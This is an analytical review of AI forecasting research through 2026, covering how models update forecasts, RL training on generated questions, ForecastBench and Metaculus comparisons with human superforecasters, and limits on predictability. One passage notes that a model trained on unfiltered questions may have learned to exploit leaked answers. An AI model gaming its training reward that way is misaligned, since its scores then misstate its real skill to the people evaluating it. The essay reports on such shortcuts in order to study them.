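Studies of how models revise forecasts have mostly reported that they revise too little. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 cases, and compared each model's revision with the human community's. They concluded that models often moved in the right direction but much too little, and sometimes moved the wrong way. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and stated their probabilities on a scale from 1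 to 10, so they couldn't express a revision from 60% to 65%.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by giving them one new fact at a time about everyday situations. On average, the models' estimates moved in the right direction in all 15 set-ups, by 16 to 29 percentage points. When "Someone said that" preceded the same fact, the estimates moved less in 13 of the 15. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but in several set-ups the estimates also moved in the wrong direction more often, which hearsay doesn't justify. The test can't show whether the estimates moved by the right amount, because nobody knows what that amount is for these situations.

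AI systems may also give more weight to bad news than to good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that models responded proportionally more to strong evidence that a patient was getting worse than to matching evidence of improvement in 67% of cases, and less in 27%. If the same bias affects political forecasts, an AI system watching a border crisis would raise its estimate of the chance of war more after signs of escalation than it would lower it after equally strong signs of calm.

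A forecaster who was nearly right to begin with has little to revise, so a large revision is not necessarily a good one. The instructions for *AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting agent, tell the model that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update". *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a fairer test, which is whether an observer can predict the revision from the starting forecast. A rational forecaster's revisions from 70% should average zero, because her forecast should already include anything she expects to learn. If a model's high forecasts tend to rise and its low ones tend to fall, it is favouring its initial view when it updates.

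### Training on what happened

The systems described so far use a procedure built around a finished language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts many questions, a program scores its answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Prediction markets supply too few questions to train a forecasting model, and a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so training on such questions would often reward bad reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead generated questions from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model removed unclear questions and kept the best one from each article. More than 40% of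 the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote or discarded those too. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

The model improved after training on 10,000 fully filtered questions but got worse after training on 30,000 unfiltered ones, perhaps because it learned to look for the leaked answer.

The model has to name an answer and give a probability *q* that it is right. The reward is

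1 + [1 − (1 − *q*)²] if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

The terms in *q* are a version of the Brier score, and they encourage honest probabilities. The extra 1 for a right answer encourages the model to guess. With the Brier terms alone, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. With the extra 1, the same guess earns 0.11. The model trained on the Brier terms alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% for the model trained on the full reward. Rewarding only right answers ruined calibration. Willingness to guess seems important for political analysis, because a name nobody else has thought of will usually start with a low probability.

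Chandak and colleagues kept future information out by using fixed monthly snapshots of news sites instead of a live search engine. They gave the model only articles published at least a month before each question's answer date. They trained it on events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from May to August, with questions drawn from different news outlets.

On 302 test questions, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model and named the right answer more often than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same training raised a Llama model's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Its forecasts about events as far off as 2028 also contradicted one another less.

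Training only on questions that ask for a name or place did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the team added 2,000 of those to the training data. A separate program chose the articles the model read, so the model learned to weigh evidence but not to find it.

### Research, judgment and blind spots

Liptay and colleagues separated those two skills with a benchmark called Bench to the Future 2. It has 1,417 questions from October 2025, mostly about politics, policy and economics, and about 15 million saved web pages. Four models first did their own research and then, in a second test, all worked from the same prepared summaries without being able to search. These are the Brier scores:

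| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus's agent performed best because it did the best research. When given the same material as the other models, Opus did worse than Gemini. The other three models did about as well with research from elsewhere as with their own.

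FutureSearch's own system scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions, against 0.130 for Opus. It averages several runs, looks at forecasts for related questions, corrects for past miscalibration, and checks its reasoning for known biases. FutureSearch also sees a difference in how the systems treat unknown unknowns. Another model ranked ten themes by their prominence in each written explanation. "Pre-mortems", in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why, made the top three in 38% of the FutureSearch system's explanations and in fewer than 10% of any other agent's. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* adds the figures for two more themes, other people's perspectives and freak events, and reports totals of 61% for its own system, 15% for Opus, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini.

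As FutureSearch says, the data can't show that asking "what am I missing?" makes forecasts better. FutureSearch's system writes explanations to a fixed plan that includes the strongest arguments on each side, so some of the gap comes from the layout. The system may also fit this set of questions unusually well, although it has kept its lead on a later set, where FutureSearch put it 0.010 ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in mid-2026.

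Human forecasters also reviewed the 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done worst, either outright or compared with FutureSearch's system. They thought most of the forecasts were good, but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. The agent tended to misjudge whether leaders would do what they said, as in Nigeria, or to overlook what they wanted.

The agent made the second kind of error when forecasting a Brazilian recycling bill. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled votes on the bill without holding one, so the agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It passed on October 29, twelve days before Brazil opened the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government an obvious reason to want a green law to present. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit. In a second run, the agent came across the summit but still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

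### Is this a world model?

Opus had almost certainly learned in training that Brazil would host COP30. Asked directly, it could probably have explained why a host government might hurry a recycling bill through. But nothing in the question about the bill prompted it to use that knowledge. This is typical of implicit knowledge, which covers an enormous range of subjects. Nobody can list its contents or be sure that the model will use the relevant part.

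The alternative is to write the model down. A Bayesian network is a graph whose points are variables and whose arrows show which variables' probabilities depend on which others, with no loops. For the Brazilian bill, one arrow might run from "host of the summit" to "government wants the bill now", and another from there to "bill passes". Anyone can inspect such a graph and dispute it. If the arrows represent causes rather than just correlations, people can also use it to estimate what an action would bring about. But somebody has to think of the summit to include it, and political situations change faster than people can redraw the graph.

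There is little evidence on which approach forecasts politics better. Using 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, Martin (2026) found in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* that a weighted, stretched average of the forecasts beat Bayesian networks. The variables in his networks were facts about the forecasts, such as how far each was from the consensus, so the result doesn't show how well maps of political causes would forecast. A mixed approach would have a language model draw the graph and a program do the arithmetic. Murphy mentions one such system, BayesAgent, but its developers tested it on general reasoning, not on yes-or-no forecasts.

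Today's AI forecasters seem to have much of what a world model needs, but in separate places. The network stores general knowledge of how governments and unions behave, while the system records the facts of the case in notes it writes for a single question. A human analyst who covers Nigeria, by contrast, keeps the same picture from one question to the next.

When an AI system has no shared picture behind its forecasts, related forecasts can contradict each other. A system might give a 40% chance of a strike by November and a 30% chance of one by December, which can't both be right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says such contradictions are normal for language models because they answer each question separately. So a program can revise fifty linked estimates every day only if someone has built the links. The paper proposes having the model reconsider the combined evidence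 behind the conflicting forecasts, since forcing the numbers to agree may just make the better forecast worse.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that agents whose forecasts are more consistent with each other are also more accurate, as we would expect if the more accurate agents had a more coherent picture of the world. But a table of base rates would also be consistent, so consistency can't show that an agent has identified the right causes.

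## How do AI forecasters compare with the best humans today?

The best AI forecasters now predict events about as accurately as the best humans. Humans still scored better in the latest results from the two most careful live comparisons, ForecastBench and Metaculus's contests between bots and pro forecasters, but chance could easily explain both differences.

Some researchers claimed as early as 2024 that AI had reached parity with human forecasters, but the evidence was poor. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. This was based on a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. The bot's raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. The bot reached 0.0934 only after a calibration correction, which the crowd's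 forecasts didn't get.

The bot's searches may also have leaked answers, because search engines sometimes misdate pages. When the researcher Danny Halawi tried the bot on a different set of questions, he couldn't reproduce the result. Knowledge at Wharton reported Tetlock's similar finding that the combined forecasts of several language models could match human forecasters, but critics suspected leaks in that study too.

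Live results were less favourable to AI. In Metaculus's first contest between bots and professional forecasters, held in the third quarter of 2024, the professionals clearly won.

### ForecastBench in July 2026

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), published on July 2, cited startup founders' trading profits as a sign that AI was overtaking the best human forecasters. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a more cautious conclusion based on ForecastBench, where superforecasters still ranked first overall, just ahead of Cassi's system.

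The institute gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would put Cassi at least that far behind about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute also counts these three submissions as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, because their p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. But 0.14 is weak support for a tie, since a slightly worse system could easily get that result if it were tested on too few questions.

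The superforecasters' score rests on few questions. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data questions for them. The overall score gives the two kinds equal weight, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a data question.

The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on these questions is small compared with the uncertainty. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better. Each figure has a 95% confidence interval about 0.035 wide, more than seven times the difference between the two figures.

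The evidence that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters is stronger for data questions. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions, with three from the company Torchcast at the top. Until shortly before then, only one system had done so. The institute expects many of the 17 to keep their lead when they reach the main leaderboard after 50 days. It also points out that these questions suit machines, since answering them mostly means looking up figures and working out base rates.

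Language models with no special tuning forecast much less accurately than the specialised systems. Harford puts their Brier Index a little over 61, slightly below the 62.8 for ordinary people.

The institute promised a fresh round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. It was still gathering them when Harford wrote about the benchmark.

### Bots against pros on the same questions

In spring 2026, 173 bots entered a Metaculus contest of 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, which Metaculus had picked largely at random. Metaculus gave the pros three days per question and let them read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the pros' forecasts.

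Metaculus then compared the pros with a team of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their results on questions the pros had not answered, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

These are the results of all six contests. The last column converts the average score into the probability the bots would have given to what actually happened if the pros had given it 80%.

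| Contest | Bot team's score against the pros | 95% interval | Bots' probability when the pros say 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73.2% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67.0% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79.0% |
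| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 79.8% |

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer contest, which implies the interval in the last row. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence of a tie. Pooling the two contests gives a score of about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4.1 to 2.1.

The pros outscored the bot team on 64% of the 99 spring questions. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win each question. The average scores were nearly level, though, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. This may be because the pros were usually a little sharper but occasionally overconfident.

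The bots also did worse than the pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but better on numerical ones (3.47). Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures because the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions.

When Metaculus ranked forecasters individually, people did much better than the team scores would suggest. In the spring, nine of the ten pros beat every bot. In the summer, four did, and pros took six of the top ten places. But the pros had seen one another's forecasts, so their individual scores included some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots got that benefit only when Metaculus combined their forecasts. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the pro team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2.

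A ministry that relied on one bot would probably have got slightly worse forecasts than one that hired the whole professional team, but it could run several bots for far less money. Hobbyists built seven of the spring's top ten bots.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. Preseen's agent came third in spring 2026, according to de Neufville. On August 20, eight days before the autumn season opened, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. Alexander later wrote that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and an Economist report on the Cup.

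De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. One reason for caution is that the leaderboard rewards answering many questions as well as accuracy. A bot can answer every question, whereas most entrants answer only those that interest them. In spring 2026, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd in a field with more than 1,100 people. Every person above it had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among the 54 people who had done so, it would have been in the bottom half.

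Persistence can't explain how a bot came to lead the summer Cup, because the best human entrants are persistent too. But because of it, a bot's finish in the top few per cent is only weak evidence of skill. The autumn season ends on January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### Is the human benchmark strong enough?

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares a "frozen" set of human forecasts with AI systems that keep improving. The result therefore depends on how well ForecastBench adjusts for differences between the old questions and the new ones.

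The adjustment is easiest to defend for market questions, where ForecastBench measures both AI systems and superforecasters against the market price. Forecasters find it easier to improve on that price when the market is unsure, so the superforecasters could look better than they are if their set had many uncertain questions. Dominus corrected for this, and their score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a slight improvement.

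Prediction markets may also be harder to beat now than in 2024. Alexander describes 2026 as the year they became a multi-billion-dollar industry. If the extra money has made prices more accurate, the comparison is unfair to the AI systems.

Data questions have no market price, so ForecastBench infers their difficulty from how well models did on them. The institute says its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

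This objection mostly doesn't apply to Metaculus's contests, because the pros make new forecasts each time. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and pointed out in July that the pros had won every contest "by a large margin". Six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the pros had won again in the spring, but that the bots had nearly caught up.

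Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Teams did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, so this probably made them less accurate. But their published score is for their median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so Cassi's system tied with a small crowd of superforecasters rather than an average superforecaster. Metaculus's pros, who could discuss every question, managed only a near tie.

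The updating part of the complaint is harder to answer. Superforecasters earned their reputation partly by revising forecasts for weeks as news came in, and three days on Metaculus leaves little time for that. Good Judgment has proposed a contest in which forecasters keep updating and real decision-makers choose the questions.

That choice matters because many of the current questions may be too easy. Good Judgment cites two supposed market questions: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters could answer both largely from sports statistics and climate records. Dominus found that on half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

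Easy questions give forecasters similar scores. If a market gives an event a 3% chance and it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 3% by only 0.0008 on the Brier score. Hundreds of such questions could hide a large difference in judgment. The hardest long-range questions may also be missing from the results, since only 57 of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered in 2024 had resolved by August 2026.

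Good Judgment says it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. The close Metaculus results are some evidence against a large hidden gap. Metaculus's questions are varied, and the pros beat the bots by 20 points on the same kinds of question in 2025, which would have been unlikely if the questions were too easy to reveal a difference.

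### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system could do well simply by repeating that price. Good Judgment complains that the institute's July announcement didn't address this, although the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5 repeated the prices almost exactly.

Dominus calculated that, in August 2026, a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

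The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so neither was just copying the market price. Being able to copy prices doesn't obviously favour AI over people, because the superforecasters also saw prices for all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus also tested whether each forecaster had beaten the market by more than luck would explain. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, he repeatedly resampled the questions to see how much the entry's average might vary. With so many tests, some entries would look good by chance. After he corrected for this, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

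The test compares the 442 with the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as scoring worse than the price "they were handed". The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the one in the prompt, so a forecaster could have improved on the price it was given and still lost. The test seems fair for systems with search tools, since they may have been able to look up the newer price.

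Before the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did beat the market. Dominus thinks it reasonable to use these figures because other people had singled out both forecasters before he ran his tests. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it topped a leaderboard based on many of the same forecasts he tested.

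Beating the market is also a demanding standard for a single system, because a price combines the views of many traders, some of whom may be using AI forecasters. An AI system can match the best humans without reliably beating the market, since the superforecasters' lead over the market doesn't hold after the correction either.

### The test on interest rates

In the Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, the AI system relied on market trackers and only matched the market. In a passage quoted by Good Judgment, the newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

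The test was a backtest with controls to keep out later information. Any leak would have helped the AI system, so leakage is unlikely to explain why the system didn't gain an edge.

Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dropped below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, but the superforecasters' certainty improved their score very little. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a forecast of 100% scores 0 when the event happens, 92% scores 0.0064 and 88% scores 0.0144. If the Fed had left rates alone, their forecast would have scored 1, the worst possible.

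The Fed normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the test covers only about 14, and these decisions are usually predictable from market prices. That sample is too small to show that superforecasters have better judgment than AI in general. Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers "structurally" can't resist a market overreaction. But developers can keep the trackers out of a system's research, and the AIA Forecaster did add some information that market prices lacked.

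### What "parity" means

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. If the pros give 80% to what happens, the spring 2026 interval is consistent with bots giving it anywhere from 76% to 82%. A difference at either end of that range would be too small to matter for most decisions, and slow to detect. At the spring contest's level of noise, a true gap of one point would take about 1,300 questions to reach twice its standard error, which is more than four years of results at three contests a year.

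Only the best specialised systems match top human forecasters. The team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the pros, about as badly as the top ten bots did in 2024. The best of Metaculus's own single-prompt bots came 18th of 173 in the spring. Alexander estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year.

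De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the pros did so in 2026, the bots tied with people who had help from AI. The superforecasters of 2024 had much weaker models to consult, so matching them is better evidence of how AI compares with unaided human judgment.

Two teams with equal average scores can also have different strengths. In spring 2026 the pros won more often but the bots won by larger margins, so their forecasts evidently differed. A decision-maker who can afford both would probably do better to combine their forecasts than to pick one team.

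Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions about whether a specific event will happen, or what a figure will be, by a certain date. Alexander reports that experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought top superforecasters were better than AI systems at conditional forecasts. He also reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at them.

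## How much better than humans could any forecaster be?

The best AI forecasters may be about to pass the best people, or both may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the second view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and were most confident of this when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

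They argue that machines far outperform people only at tasks where some human weakness matters a great deal, as slowness does in chess, and they think few real tasks are like that. In geopolitics, they say, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and human forecasters have little left to remove. They give no measurement to support this. They also admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, so if AI pulled ahead by being better calibrated, people could disagree about whether the prediction had failed.

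*AI and Its Consequences*, a set of rival predictions, gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI. That date has passed, and each side can claim to be right, because systems that tie with superforecasters are presumably better than most trained people but haven't beaten the teams Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

The two men don't seem to have commented publicly on forecasting since AI caught up with human forecasters. In May 2026, Kapoor defended their general view in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, but he was writing about jobs and the misuse of AI.

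Alexander usually disagrees with them, but said in July that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction and called it "a great test case". If AI forecasting levels off at the human level, he thinks they may also be right that AI won't far surpass people at persuasion or research. If it keeps improving, he expects the same of AI's other skills. He thought a year would give a good idea of the answer and two years would settle it.

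Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, also expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than people. But in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* he argues that this would tell us little about AI in general. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that even a superintelligence couldn't be good at, because it involves no skill. Reeves seems right that if AI forecasters stop improving, the reason could be the nature of politics rather than a limit on machine intelligence. It would be more informative if they kept improving, because Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as one of their two examples.

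### The floor under a score

A forecaster's expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², is the irreducible error plus her own error, where *p* is the event's chance given the available information and *q* is her forecast. Suppose half the questions in a set are about events with a 90% chance and half are about events with a 30% chance. The irreducible errors are 0.09 and 0.21, so even a perfect forecaster should expect an average score of 0.15. Less perfect forecasters would do as follows:

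| Forecaster | Answer when the chance is 90% | Answer when the chance is 30% | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 30% | 0.15 |
| Off by 10 points | 80% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Off by 20 points | 70% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Knows only the overall rate | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

Being wrong by ten percentage points on every question adds only 0.01 to a forecaster's expected Brier score, and it would take about 240 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Being wrong by 20 points, such as forecasting 50% for an event with a 30% chance, adds 0.04. Two forecasters can therefore have similar scores and very different ideas of what is going on.

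Average scores can hide even more of a forecaster's skill when some events are rare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions about coin-flip events and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125, where lower is better. Another has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, and scores about 0.1 overall. The second forecaster looks clearly better, but a foreign ministry might much prefer the first if the rare events were coups.

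The floor also depends on what a forecaster can find out. In the table, a person who knows only that 60% of these events happen can't do better than 0.24. Suppose she learns a fact that separates the 90% cases from the 30% cases, such as whether the army has been paid. Her floor drops to 0.15. In general,

new floor = old floor − variance of the better-informed probabilities.

Here the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so their variance is 0.09 and the floor is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. If another fact split the 30% cases into half at 55% and half at 5%, the floor would fall again, to about 0.12.

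Narayanan and Kapoor use "irreducible" error to mean the error that chance would still cause if a forecaster knew everything knowable. Nobody can observe this directly, only the scores that forecasters get. Luck aside, a forecaster's score shows that the irreducible error is no higher than that score, but it could be far lower.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found that one set of good outside forecasts had not reached the lowest possible error. After calibration, those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757 on 4,974 questions. The best language model on its own was much less accurate, scoring 0.0946. But mixing the models' forecasts into the outside ones, according to how competent the models were, lowered their score from 0.0757 to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35%.

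### What weather forecasting suggests

Sceptics often argue that chaos limits forecasting. In a chaotic system, small errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If the errors double every two days, halving them at the start adds only two days of useful forecasts, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20. Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for daily weather at about two weeks, following the work of Edward Lorenz in the 1960s, though *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes this.

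Forecasters knew that weather prediction had a limit, but not how close they were to it. Six-day forecasts have improved a great deal since 1990, decades after Lorenz's work. Political forecasts could also have a lot of room to improve, but nobody has even a rough equivalent of the two-week figure for politics.

The limit also depends on how detailed the forecast has to be. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) reports modest skill four to six weeks ahead for weather averaged over a week or two. Slower patterns can be predictable years ahead. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on such limits, describes climate models that could predict a slow swing in Pacific Ocean temperatures about seven years ahead. The limit can also change, and in these models it fell to 2.3 years with high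 greenhouse gas emissions.

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, goes further on how the level of detail affects what can be predicted. The molecules in a room move chaotically, but a simple law relates the air's pressure to its volume and temperature. Sornette thinks much of what people call unpredictable only seems so because they know too little or have chosen a poor question. He says financial crashes have warning signs, and that his group warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices. These signs don't show exactly when a crash will come, which makes them less useful for questions with a deadline, and he gives no count of false alarms. Still, the point about detail seems right for politics. It may be impossible to say on which day a protest will turn violent, but fairly easy to say that a bankrupt government with an unpaid army will probably face unrest this year.

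Accuracy falls as the forecast looks further ahead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week in advance and almost settled a few hours before. Its ranking leaves out forecasts from the last three hours, when access to fresh news matters more than reasoning. Facts like the one that separates the 90% cases from the 30% cases emerge over time, and research can sometimes uncover them sooner. A forecaster's advantage can therefore be measured by how much earlier they reach a given accuracy. In IARPA's tournament, superforecasters' lead over untrained people was nearly as long as the time a question stayed open. An AI system with a similar lead over superforecasters would be extremely valuable, even if it could ultimately see no further than they could.

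Even a forecaster who knew everything about the present might not be able to predict the future accurately. Xu and colleagues describe a simulated epidemic in which researchers knew the state of every person. They restarted it 1,000 times from the same moment, and the final number of infections varied. The simulation shows how a few early chance events can decide a large outcome, but it can't show how much chance there is in the real world, because its own randomness was built in.

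### The Lawfare argument

Joel Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in the Lawfare article *Myth of the AI Oracle* that AI will not end intelligence surprises. He points out that AI systems often lack the data they need, for example on North Korea, and that disinformation corrupts some of the data they do have.

Brenner also warns against relying on the past. In 1962, the US stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. He says a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

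That may be true, but the analysts who made the error were human. The case also shows how much information matters. After a U-2 photographed the missile sites on October 14, analysts didn't need unusual foresight to know they were there. Better reasoning could have made them less certain beforehand, but it could hardly have replaced the photographs.

Brenner argues that the future is not determined, so the same situation can lead to several outcomes. He expects political forecasts to remain less accurate than weather forecasts because politics has no clear boundaries and governments react to one another, whereas the weather doesn't change when people prepare for it. He may be right, but AI could still become much better than people at forecasting politics, because these limits apply to every forecaster.

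He goes too far when he calls the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". Superforecasters have been giving useful probabilities for political events since 2011, at least over periods of months, though he may well be right about periods of decades.

### How predictable are people?

Social scientists have tried to measure how predictable people's lives are, with discouraging results. Xu and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, which gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15. The best entries explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship and 19% of the variation in school grades. For the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job, they explained no more than 6%. Complex models did barely better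 than very simple ones.

The fact that so many methods fail in the same way suggests that they are close to the lowest error possible with that set of data, though other data might allow a lower one. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) used in-depth interviews to study why children who look identical in the data have different lives. Some of the causes were events that happened after the data ended. Others were facts that researchers could have measured but hadn't, or had recorded only in coarse categories. The teams couldn't look for those missing facts, but an AI forecaster with search tools can look for some of them.

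Experiments with groups are better evidence of real unpredictability. In one, researchers divided 14,341 people among separate online music markets offering the same 48 unfamiliar songs. When people could see what others in their market were downloading, a song could do very well in one market and badly in another, especially if its quality was middling.

A later experiment asked 4,581 people about 20 new issues, such as robot lawyers. Some were in groups where they saw how members of their own political party had already answered. A party could end up supporting an idea in one of these groups and opposing it in another. The first ten people's answers predicted the result much better than the parties' existing leanings did.

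A forecaster who understood both American parties perfectly could not have said in advance which would favour robot lawyers, but she could have made a good guess after seeing ten answers. Similarly, a study of four websites found that the time an item took to reach its first five users was enough to predict with over 70% accuracy whether it would become popular. For outcomes like these, AI's advantage may come mostly from watching thousands of issues at once and noticing early movement, and much less from understanding the people involved better.

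Established institutions are often more predictable. Xu and colleagues also describe a model that predicted how a US Supreme Court justice would vote from the justices' past votes alone, with no information about the subject of the case. It did better than assuming that the justice would side with the majority of the other eight. But the court became less predictable between the 1950s and the 2000s. The limit on predictability probably varies across politics, so a forecaster could be near it on court votes and far from it on coalition talks.

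### Guesses about the remaining room

Reeves's doubts about AI come partly from a study he co-wrote in 2010. It compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenue, and the markets were only slightly better. He thinks most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather.

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try to make games hard to predict, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier scores were 0.04 better than those from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where the questions were mostly geopolitical, pro forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13. The 2010 study had tested whether close games explained its result. In football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record,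 one market's typical error was 13.0, against 13.5 for a model that used little more than each team's record.

Alexander is probably right that politics is more predictable than sport. But much of the 0.13 must come from easy questions, like his example of whether the US will bomb Canada next month. The figure measures how much error forecasters have already removed, not how much they could still remove.

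He then made rough guesses about the limit, on a scale where pro forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. AI would reach 56 if its final lead over people is like the markets' lead over simple models, and 85 if it is like the lead of chess programs over human champions. He calls this napkin maths, and it assumes that forecasting has as much room for improvement as those other activities, which is the point in dispute.

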